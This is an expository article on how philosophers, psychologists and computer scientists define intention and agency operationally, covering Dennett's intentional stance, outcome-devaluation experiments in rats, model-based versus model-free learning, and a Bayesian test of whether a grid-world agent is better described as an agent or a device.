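# Operational definitions of intention and agency for artificial agents

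## Intention, agency and what an observer can see

An operational definition of a concept is a rule for deciding from observations whether the concept applies. Temperature has had one for centuries, but there is no agreed one for intention or agency. In ordinary use, a person acts intentionally when she does something on purpose, rather than by reflex, by accident or as a side effect of something else. Agency is the broader capacity to act on an environment in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers, computer scientists and artificial life researchers have proposed definitions of both that an observer could apply to a robot, a program or an animal without first assuming that it has a mind.

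Intentional action is hard to define operationally because philosophers usually define it by things that no instrument records. The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science opens with the example of a person's arm going up. She acts if she raises it to reach a book, but not if someone lifts her wrist or a muscle spasms. The arm may follow the same path in all three cases. On most accounts, the difference is in her reasons, in the beliefs and desires that caused the movement, or in her understanding of the movement as her own.

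People can still judge one another's intentions, partly because they can ask and partly because they are all human. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts doubt that such similarity will help much with machines, which may differ greatly from humans. Their proposed definition uses five statistical measures based only on data about what a system does and what happens around it.

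### Intention, intentional action and aboutness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. For machines, the important distinction is between an action and the state of intending it. An action happens at a particular time and a camera can film it, but a person can intend to act for months before acting, and may never act.

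The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of intention, which he took to be a commitment to a plan. A woman who wants more than anything else to be at the sea on Saturday has a strong desire, but she intends to go only once she has settled on going. She then stops weighing the trip against others and starts looking up trains. Her commitment resists reconsideration, requires her to work out how to get there, and controls what she does on the day unless something intervenes.

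Someone can intend to review a book and never open it. Bratman argued that one can also do a thing intentionally without having intended that very thing. Suppose someone tries for two results at once, knowing that she can achieve only one. Whichever she achieves, she achieves intentionally. But she cannot rationally have intended both, since she knew she could not achieve both, and nothing singles out either as the one she intended. Bratman therefore rejected the Simple View, on which doing A intentionally requires an intention to do A. Critics reply that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency among intentions.

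Behavioural evidence that an act was intentional is therefore not yet evidence that the agent had stored a plan to do it. Pandžić and colleagues assume that an intentional action and the intention to perform it are suitably related, but assume nothing about the intention as a mental state.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which is different from intention. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and so is a newspaper forecast. A fear of dogs is about dogs, though nobody intends anything by fearing them. Some philosophers hold that human thought has original intentionality, while texts and machines have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who write and build them. A device could have states about the temperature, with either kind of intentionality, and still do nothing on purpose.

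### Reasons, plans and the first person

The best-known philosophical test for intentional action comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know that she was doing the thing, or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if she answers "For no particular reason." Whether an action is intentional also depends on how it is described. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank, in which case he intentionally saws the plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. The test is hard to apply to machines. A thermostat cannot answer the question, and if a program prints a reason, that output is more behaviour, and someone still has to establish its connection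 to the action. Anscombe asked whether even people can determine their intentions just by what they say they are.

Computer scientists adopted Bratman's account in the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program holds explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans and has rules for revising them. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave this model its standard logic. They define an intention as a goal that the agent has chosen and is committed to, and they make the commitment precise by stating when the agent may drop the goal. In the strictest case, the agent keeps the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. They meant these principles partly as specifications for artificial agents, and the model works well for that purpose because the programmer writes the goals in and knows where they are. It is much less helpful for a system that somebody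 else built or trained, in which no variable is labelled "goal".

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that machines are not agents because they cannot form intentions. Forming an intention, she argued, requires a first-person perspective, which machines lack and which no third-person description can replace. Her example is J. Johnson, a millionaire who loses his memory. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, without believing that he himself is wealthy. In her view, a computer that prints "I" does not show that it has this perspective, just as printing "pain" would not show that it has feelings. She also held that nobody can state empirical conditions sufficient for a first-person perspective. If that is right, and intention does require such a perspective, then no set of measurements could establish that a machine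 has an intention.

Critics have mostly disputed the premise that intentions need a first-person perspective. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, challenges it using Donald Davidson's account, in which a person acts with an intention if a favourable attitude and a belief about means cause the action in the right way. This account doesn't require the thought "I shall do this", and a caveman who had to think it before climbing a tree to escape a tiger would lose precious seconds. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, describe a man called François who ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot and wants François not to be shot. They consider this explanation complete, although neither the belief nor the desire is first-personal. Baker herself later allowed infants and animals a "rudimentary" first-person perspective, and with it a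 minimal form of agency.

These replies weaken the case against machine agency, but they give an observer little to measure. Davidson's phrase "in the right way" has to exclude cases like that of a conspirator who plans to shake as a signal and then shakes because the plan makes him nervous. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. An observer would need to know what went on inside him to tell the right causal route from the wrong one.

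### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the observer instead, asking how we predict what a thing will do. He distinguished three strategies. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a close reading of Dennett's chapter "True Believers", illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. Suppose the robot stops cleaning and drives towards its charger.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the robot will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, using voltages, currents and the torque on each wheel. In principle this method works for everything, but for a robot it is far too laborious. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the robot will do what its makers designed it to do, such as start its docking routine when the battery is low. This takes much less work, but it fails when the robot breaks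 or operates in conditions it wasn't designed for. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the robot as a rational agent, and doesn't need to know anything about its wiring or software. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation (the battery is low, the charger is in the hall), and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose (to go on cleaning). She then predicts that it will do what serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

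Dennett then made the stronger claim that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, so there is no further question of whether the system *really* has them. Whether a system has them does depend partly on the observer. Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle would not need the intentional stance, and would see people as people see thermostats. But Dennett thought the Martians would miss a real pattern in human behaviour that supports good predictions with very little effort.

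Dennett applied the idea even to thermostats. One can attribute perhaps half a dozen beliefs and desires to an ordinary thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. These beliefs are thin, because if an engineer connects the same mechanism to a water tank, the state that meant "too cold" now means "too empty". As the device gains more ways of sensing its surroundings and acting on them, such swaps become harder, because its organisation fits one kind of environment more closely. Dennett saw no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins.

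Of the positions so far, the intentional stance comes closest to an operational definition, since it needs only behaviour and a record of predictions. It is still far from a measurement because it states no threshold for "reliably" and no limit on which beliefs and desires the observer may choose. Formal versions try to supply both.

### Anthropomorphic and reductionist accounts

Dennett, Davidson and the designers of belief-desire-intention systems all start from the human model of belief, desire and choice and ask whether a system's behaviour fits it. These accounts are anthropomorphic, a term used here without criticism. A reductionist account instead defines intention by measurable features of behaviour and of its relation to the environment, and attributes no beliefs or goals to the system. Pandžić and colleagues describe their approach as reductionist and admit its "strong behaviorist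 tone".

Each type of account has its own risk. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who take human intentional action as the model case struggle to give a positive account of simpler agency. A cat pouncing on a mouse and a bird building a nest behave purposively, whether or not they reason about what they do, and an artificial system might behave purposively in ways unlike either animals or humans. A reductionist account avoids this narrowness but may measure something other than agency. Someone has to show that things with the statistical profile it picks out act on purpose, and the only uncontroversial examples to check it against are human.

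Many proposals lie between the two. For instance, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, model an agent anthropomorphically, as having beliefs and preferences, but grade its agency by empowerment. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect what it will observe, and it can be computed without reference to desire.

### The interaction loop and four kinds of evidence

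Nearly all the definitions model a system interacting with its environment in discrete time steps. At step *t*, the environment sends the system events, written E_t, such as a single temperature reading or several readings and a message. The system responds with an action, A_(t+1), which may change the environment. The environment then sends new events, and the cycle repeats. Neither the system nor the environment can depend on the other's future behavior.

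The picture requires that the system has already been separated from its environment. A heater, for example, could be counted as part of the thermostat or part of the room. Pandžić and colleagues concede that they have no general method for deciding, and treat the division as a working assumption.

Given the loop, an observer may have four kinds of evidence, and definitions differ considerably in which they require. The most limited is a single trajectory, one recorded sequence of events and actions. Suppose a machine receives one of two possible events at each step, and its action depends only on the events so far. Over ten steps, it might have to act after any of 2,046 event histories (two of length one, four of length two, up to 1,024 of length ten), and one trajectory shows its action after only ten of them. To conclude anything about the rest, the observer must assume some regularity,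 for example that the machine's action depends only on the latest event, by a rule that stays the same over time.

The policy is the whole rule: for every possible history, the probability of each action,

P(A_(t+1) = a | E_1, A_2, E_2, …, A_t, E_t).

An observer who has a copy of a program can in principle work out its policy by running it from any starting history as often as she likes, but she can't work out an animal's policy by watching it in a field.

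An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what changes. Records of a heated room will show that the heater tends to run when the room is cold, but an observer who did not know how heating works could not tell from them whether the cold switches the heater on or the heater makes the room cold. She could find out by holding a bag of ice against the sensor in a warm room and seeing whether the heater starts. An observer who knows the system's policy already knows what it would do if she fed it other events, but not what would happen if she cut a wire inside it or changed how its actions affect the room.

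Lastly, an observer can examine the system's physical state, such as the bend of the metal strip in an old thermostat, the contents of a computer's memory, or the activity of a neural network. These are different from mental states. To say that the thermostat believes the room is cold is to interpret a physical fact, such as the strip having bent by two millimetres. Dennett held that an internal feature can represent something only because of its role in regulating behaviour. A definition can therefore include the bend of the strip as a variable, alongside events and actions, without being anthropomorphic or assuming anything about beliefs.

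### Two machines and three measures

Two simple machines are useful test cases. Both control a heater, and at each step both receive the event "cold" or "warm". The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". The other machine ignores the event and rolls a die, switching the heater on for even numbers and off for odd numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that the two events are equally common and that a window is open, so the temperature depends on the weather and not on the heater.

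Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, about a variable. For an action A it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions and the result comes out in bits. With two equally likely actions the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If the heater were on nine times in ten, it would be −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "on" would usually be right. An action that never varies has an entropy of 0.

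Both machines have the heater on half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit for each and does not tell them apart. What separates them is how much uncertainty remains once the observer knows the event, written H(A | E). For the thermostat nothing remains. For the die-thrower the whole bit remains. Mutual information is the reduction,

I(A; E) = H(A) − H(A | E).

A worn thermostat that responds correctly only three times in four falls in between.

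| Machine | H(A) | H(A \| E) | I(A; E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Worn thermostat | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Die-thrower | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Mutual information is symmetrical and shows only that two variables are statistically dependent, so it can mislead an observer. Suppose the weather changes slowly, so that each event matches the one before it nine times in ten. The thermostat's successive actions then resemble each other too. An observer who knows its last action still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next, so the two actions share 0.53 bits of information. The observer might mistake this for memory, or even for persistence in a plan, but the thermostat has neither, and the continuity comes entirely from the weather.

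Conditional mutual information can expose this kind of mistake. It is the mutual information between two variables for an observer who already knows a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

Once the observer knows the current event, the thermostat's last action adds 0 bits about its next one, which is correct because the thermostat has no memory. If the observer instead starts out knowing the last action, the current event adds 0.47 bits about the next one, compared with a full bit if she doesn't know the last action. Conditioning can also increase the information a variable provides. In a corridor with a light switch at each end, an observer can't infer anything about whether the light is on from the position of one switch unless she also knows the position of the other, in which case she can tell for certain.

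These figures assume that the observer knows the probabilities. In practice she has to estimate them from a record, and a short record tends to make mutual information look higher than it is. For example, two independent coins tossed together twenty times will nearly always show a little mutual information.

Whether the thermostat is an agent is disputed. It responds to its surroundings and, with the window shut, holds the room near a target, but it does so by a very simple reflex. Dennett would grant it a few thin beliefs, and many people would grant it none. Its score under a definition is therefore a good indication of where that definition sets the lower limit of agency. The die-thrower should score badly under any definition. Nobody can predict it, so a measure that gives credit for unpredictability, because free choices are hard to predict, may wrongly count it as an agent. Pandžić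 and colleagues use a die-throwing agent to make this point, but they allow an exception if the agent has a higher-level intention to be surprised. It would then have thrown the die on purpose, though a record of the heater going on and off would look the same either way.

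## Testing whether an action depends on the value of its outcome

A rat can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?" about its actions. When a well-trained rat presses a lever and food drops into the tray, it may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing, as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. Watching the rat isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so an experimenter has to change something and see whether the pressing changes too.

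The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson built a definition on this idea in *The intentionality of animal action* (1990). They count an animal's action as intentional only if experiments show that it comes from a belief that the action causes an outcome, combined rationally with a desire for that outcome. The action must change when the outcome becomes worth more or less to the animal (the desire criterion), and it must depend on the causal link between action and outcome (the belief criterion). *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later statement of the theory, combines these criteria by requiring that a change in the outcome's value affect the action through that link, which excludes a rat that presses a lever less because it feels unwell.

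### Devaluing a rat's food

The standard test of the desire criterion predates the definition and comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it ate that food, which made it ill. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for, and the control group came to dislike the free food. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

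The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls. Illness alone can't explain this, because the controls had been ill too, and a later test confirmed that the controls' aversion was about as strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to nasty food, because no food came. They had learned separately that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad, and their pressing reflected both.

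Satiety, like illness, can lower a food's value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing, and on another day on a different flavour, so each mouse served as its own control. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

An experimenter tests the belief criterion by changing what the action causes. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenter then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird kept pecking, lost its food and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

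The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food gets food, if approaching works perhaps 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the cycle does not fit such a belief. The pecking came back after trials in which the bird had held off and been fed, which should have taught it to hold off. The reply is convincing for this pigeon, because its pecking followed the relation between signal and food, and the relation between pecking and food had no sensible effect on it.

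### How an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams later found that moderately trained rats press the lever less once their food has lost its value, but rats with much more training carry on as before. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design, in which experimenters train some rats moderately and others extensively, then devalue the food for half of each group. If devaluation reduces pressing only in the moderately trained rats, that is a sign that the extensively trained rats have formed a habit.

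The test therefore classifies each action separately, since the same rat can press a lever intentionally one week and out of habit in a later one, with no visible change in the movement. Because the definition excludes habits, it is narrower than ordinary usage. Most people would say that an experienced driver changes gear on purpose, even if she would still reach for the gear stick in an automatic, where she has no need to change gear.

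The amount of training only roughly predicts whether a rat's action will depend on the value of its outcome. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions, sensitive after sixteen, and insensitive again after extended training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. Different reward schedules may partly explain these results. The alcohol rats were on a ratio schedule, where pressing twice as often earns about twice as much. The other rats were on an interval schedule, where a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so faster pressing earns little more. According to *Actions and Habits*, an animal's belief that its action works depends on the correlation it experiences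 between its rate of action and the rate of reward, and a ratio schedule keeps that correlation high.

The evidence from people is less consistent. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* describes the effect of training as well replicated in both animals and humans, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that failed to produce habits in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters who fail to make an outcome undesirable can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. If someone still wants the reward, continuing to work for it is not evidence of a habit.

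### Model-free and model-based learning

Computer scientists have a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. A model-free learner keeps one number for each action, an estimate of how well that action has paid. After each reward *r* it adjusts the number by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The learner keeps no record of what the reward was. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth, and works out the value of an action from the two when it has to choose.

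Suppose one press always delivers one pellet, a pellet is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and α is 0.2. After long training, both learners value pressing at 1. The experimenter then poisons the pellets while the learners have no access to the lever, so a pellet is now worth −1. (The simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* also uses the values 1 and −1.) The model-based learner multiplies the probability of a pellet, 1, by its new worth and gets −1. Doing nothing is worth more, so it doesn't press even once after the poisoning. The model-free learner has not pressed since the poisoning, so it still values pressing at 1 and presses.

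If no food comes during the test, the model-free learner's number falls to 0.8 after one press, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. A control learner whose pellets are still good would show the same decline, which is why the experiment needs a control group. The test omits food because bad pellets would lower the number faster, to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. After four pellets the model-free learner would stop as well, and the experimenter could not tell the two learners apart.

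*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an intermediate kind of learner that uses the successor representation, a table of how often each later situation tends to follow from the present one. A program can learn this table by the same sort of step-by-step correction as the model-free learner, then multiply each entry by the current value of that situation. It would stop pressing for poisoned pellets at once, without working through a sequence of steps. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore good evidence that a system keeps track of which outcome its action produces separately from how good that outcome is, but weaker evidence that it plans. A planner can choose another route as soon as it learns that a corridor has closed, whereas a simple successor table would still contain the old routes until new experience corrected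 them.

### The two-step task

An ordinary devaluation experiment makes one large change in value and offers one chance to observe the response. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that produces small changes in value on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and option B has the reverse odds. She then chooses again in the state she reaches and either wins money or does not. The chances of winning drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

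Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learners, because after a common transition both tend to repeat a rewarded choice. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and wins. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the final reward becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner values A at 0.7 × V(*a*) + 0.3 × V(*b*), and B at 0.3 × V(*a*) + 0.7 × V(*b*). If the win raises V(*b*) by 0.1, A gains 0.03 and B gains 0.07, so this learner becomes more likely to switch to B.

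Seventeen people each did 201 trials. As a group, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two kinds of learning to each person's choices, and the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. A person's choices on this task can therefore come from both processes.

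Researchers later used the task to test artificial agents. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent neural network, one whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. They then froze the network's connections to stop further training and gave it the task. The network still adapted to rewards through changes in its activity, and its choices had the model-based pattern. A model-free training algorithm can evidently produce a system that does not choose like a model-free learner, so knowing how a network was trained is not enough to predict how it will respond to a change in value.

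Whether the pattern amounts to planning is less clear. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that reproduce it without planning. One learns, by model-free methods, what to choose after each combination of last state and last result. It acquires rules such as "after a reward in *a*, choose A" and "after a reward in *b*, choose B". If it chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and is rewarded, the second rule makes it switch to B, as a planner would, but without representing that B usually leads to *b*. A recurrent network that can remember its last state and reward could learn such rules.

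The usual analysis can also go wrong for a statistical reason. Akam and colleagues simplified the task so that one state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with these probabilities swapping between blocks of trials. An ordinary model-free agent then seemed to take transitions into account, though it was built to ignore them. A reward after a common transition, or no reward after a rare one, usually means that the agent chose the better option. It tends to choose that option when it already strongly prefers it, and the same preference leads it to choose the option again. Akam and colleagues corrected this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one, but the correction does not detect the agent with the learned rules.

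People have little to gain from planning on the original task. With parameters tuned to maximize reward, the simulated model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%, while choosing at random won on 50%. On the simplified task, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%, but the simplification also made it easier to mistake something else for planning.

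One remedy is to change what the first choice leads to. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed the transitions, so that A began to lead mostly to *b*. An agent that still follows the rule "after a reward in *a*, choose A" then usually ends up in the wrong state, whereas a model-based agent can learn the new transitions and change its choice. This rules out the simple fixed rules, though an agent with a longer memory might learn a rule that also takes recent transitions into account. Reversing the transitions also brings the task closer to Heyes and Dickinson's definition, because the task then varies both what an action causes and what the result is worth.

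### Failing the test

A system may fail the test because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Dickinson and Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changes their pressing for sugar solution only if they have already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty, because they have to learn what the solution is worth to a thirsty rat. An experimenter who didn't know this might see no change and conclude that the pressing was not intentional. Heyes and Dickinson use this case to concede that a failed test never proves that an action was not intentional. They still want some results to count against intention, because people readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light in terms of what it wants.

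They give a similar answer to the objection that beliefs and desires can cause behaviour that makes no sense in terms of their content, like the shaking of the conspirator whose plan made him nervous. They accept that this may happen, but ask how an observer could tell such behaviour from behaviour that no belief or desire caused. Their test leaves these cases out because it cannot detect them.

Heyes and Dickinson also insist on testing in unusual conditions, because evolution has fitted animals' behaviour to their normal surroundings, where even a reflex looks sensible. The same caution applies to a neural network, because training has fitted its behaviour to the situations it encountered. But lowering the value of an outcome can be difficult with a network. Wang's network received its rewards as inputs, so an experimenter could alter them after training. Many networks get no reward signal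 once training ends, so the experimenter must find another input that indicates to the network that the outcome has lost its value.

The thermostat appears to pass half of the test, because it stops heating at once when someone turns its dial down, much as if a warm room had lost its value. But if someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep switching it on indefinitely whenever the room is cold. It fails the belief criterion, because its response to cold does not depend on what the response causes. The die-throwing machine passes neither half, because nothing anyone does to the room or the heater affects the die.

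## Attributing beliefs and goals that fit the behaviour

A devaluation experiment requires someone to interfere with the system, for example by poisoning its food or replacing its heater. Dennett's intentional stance requires only an observer, but Dennett did not specify a baseline that the observer's predictions must outperform. If one observer treats a robot as an agent and another treats it as a mechanism, his account gives them no calculation that would settle the disagreement.

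In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) have an observer describe the same record of behaviour as the output of a mechanical rule and as the pursuit of a goal, then compare how probable each description makes the record. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from the system's whole policy and ask which beliefs and goals would make it rational. Both groups build on Dennett's work, but they disagree about whether behaviour can distinguish agents from everything else.

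### Working back from actions to goals

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows an agent's actions, and usually its environment, and looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) applied this idea to people, modelling a person as a rational planner and inferring her intentions from what she did.

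Suppose a woman is crossing a square with a bakery to the north and a bank to the east. An observer assumes that she steps towards her goal nine times in ten, and otherwise steps in one of the other three directions at random. A step north then has a probability of 0.9 if she wants the bakery and about 0.033 if she wants the bank, so each step north multiplies the odds in favour of the bakery by 27.

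This method always finds a goal. If a ball rolled north across the square, the observer would conclude that it wanted to reach the bakery. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal a system is optimising, and proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness to measure how far the system is optimising a goal at all. Orseau and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning but also consider the alternative explanation that the system has no goal.

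### Device or agent

A device, in this sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from the history of events and actions. An agent is a utility function, which represents a goal by giving each outcome a number, together with the assumption that the system usually chooses the best action for that goal. An observer can describe any system either way, but one description often works much better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. By contrast, it is much easier to describe the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as wanting to win at Go. The network can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but described as a device it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

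The observer usually doesn't know which device or which goal to try, so she averages over all the candidates, giving each a weight that reflects how plausible it was before she saw any behaviour:

P(actions | events, device) = Σ_d w_d P(actions | events, d)

P(actions | events, agent) = Σ_u w_u P(actions | events, u)

Here *d* runs over the possible devices and *u* over the possible utility functions, and the weights in each sum add up to 1. She also starts out giving "device" and "agent" a probability of 1/2 each. These equal priors cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

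P(agent | record) = P(actions | events, agent) / [P(actions | events, agent) + P(actions | events, device)].

Since the observer considers no third possibility, she gets a verdict even on a record that fits neither description.

A perfectly rational agent would never take a wrong step, so a single mistake would rule it out. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues give the agent an error rate, ε. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They do not pick a value for ε but average over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Suppose there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. If the system takes the best action on *k* of *T* steps, the probability of its actions, given the goal, is

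(1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. Every mistake makes the record less probable, but none makes it impossible.

Their experiments take place in a grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. The observer knows the map and works out the best moves towards each balloon in advance. A device doesn't have a map. It reacts only to its context, which consists of its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead of it: a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing. That makes 24 contexts, and about 10^14 different ways of assigning a move to each. Devices make errors too, so the observer averages over all the probabilities that a device might give the four moves in each context.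 If the system has been in a context *n* times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that context contributes a factor of

3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!,

and the observer multiplies the factors for all the contexts together.

### A worked example

The following example, which is not in the paper, illustrates these formulas. The triangle moves right ten times along an open hall. Each step is the single best move towards the red balloon and happens in the same context, with an empty cell ahead and a previous move to the right.

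If the triangle wants the red balloon, the first step has a probability of 1/2, because the observer knows nothing yet about its error rate. Each correct step makes a low error rate more likely, so the second step has a probability of 2/3, the third 3/4 and the tenth 10/11. The ten probabilities multiply to 1/11. Multiplying this by the red balloon's weight of 1/4 gives the record a probability of about 0.0227 under the agent description, ignoring the small contribution of other goals. The device description starts with four equally likely moves, so the first step has a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5 and the tenth 10/13. These ten probabilities multiply to 1/286, or about 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

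If the triangle moves right five times, meets a wall and then moves up five times, always taking the best route to the red balloon, the agent description still gives these moves a probability of 0.0227. The device description must cover three contexts: moving right in the open, facing the wall, and moving up in the open. What the observer learned in one context doesn't help her in another, so the probability under the device description drops to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35, or about 0.0001, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 0.99. The agent description has the advantage when a goal explains what a system does in many different situations.

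Spreading the prior over more goals reduces this advantage. If the observer had started with 400 equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the extra ones fitted the straight path, the red balloon would have a weight of 1/400. The probability that the system is an agent would then be 0.06. An observer who considers almost any goal possible needs a longer record before she can conclude that the system has one.

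### Six paths through the grid

Orseau and colleagues made the triangle follow six kinds of path. No program was pursuing the balloons, so the results show which description fits each path but not how it came about.

| Path | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 1.00 |
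| Heads for one balloon, then turns away to another | 1.00 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 0.08 |

The circling triangle is easy to describe by its immediate reactions, and no balloon explains why it would circle. A simple rule for turning at walls covers everything the triangle in the second row does, though an observer might say it wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues take this as a sign that the triangle loses its apparent agency once a simple mechanical description is available. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the agent description could not use it.

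The slow path to the blue balloon counts as agency even though it takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device that knew only the cell ahead would be unlikely to get there. The device description has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 here, compared with 1 in 1,000 on the direct path to the magenta balloon. A higher probability of "agent" may therefore mean only that the record is longer or that the device description fits worse, so it doesn't show that a system pursues its goal more efficiently.

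For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues used a switching prior. Baker and colleagues had observed that people often change goals partway, and if an agent is assumed to have one fixed goal, it appears to make a long series of mistakes when it turns round. Under the switching prior, an agent at step *t* switches to another goal with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps its current one. This lowers the probability of a record without switches by a factor of at most t + 1, which is a small penalty for an agent that keeps one goal.

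Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each description's probability, so a lower score is better, and each point lower means a probability about 2.7 times higher. The device description scores 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal 92.1, and an agent that can switch goals 30.3. The switching prior therefore changes the observer's confident verdict on the triangle from device to agent. Allowing for changes of mind seems reasonable, but an observer who allowed frequent changes without penalty could explain almost any path as a series of abandoned plans.

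The random path is the grid-world version of the die-throwing machine. The device description scores 141.6 and the agent description 144.1, which gives "device" a probability of 0.92. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either. The triangle counts as a device only because the agent description is slightly worse, so the 0.92 is not a good reason to be confident that it follows a rule.

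*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Applying it elsewhere requires a list of goals, a class of devices and a way of computing the best actions for every goal. The test also measures something different from what the rat experiments measure. Heyes and Dickinson would call an overtrained rat's lever presses a habit, but this test would probably count the rat as an agent as long as its food was good, because going straight to the lever looks like efficient pursuit of food.

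### The thermostat and the universal prior

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as following a rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as pursuing a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

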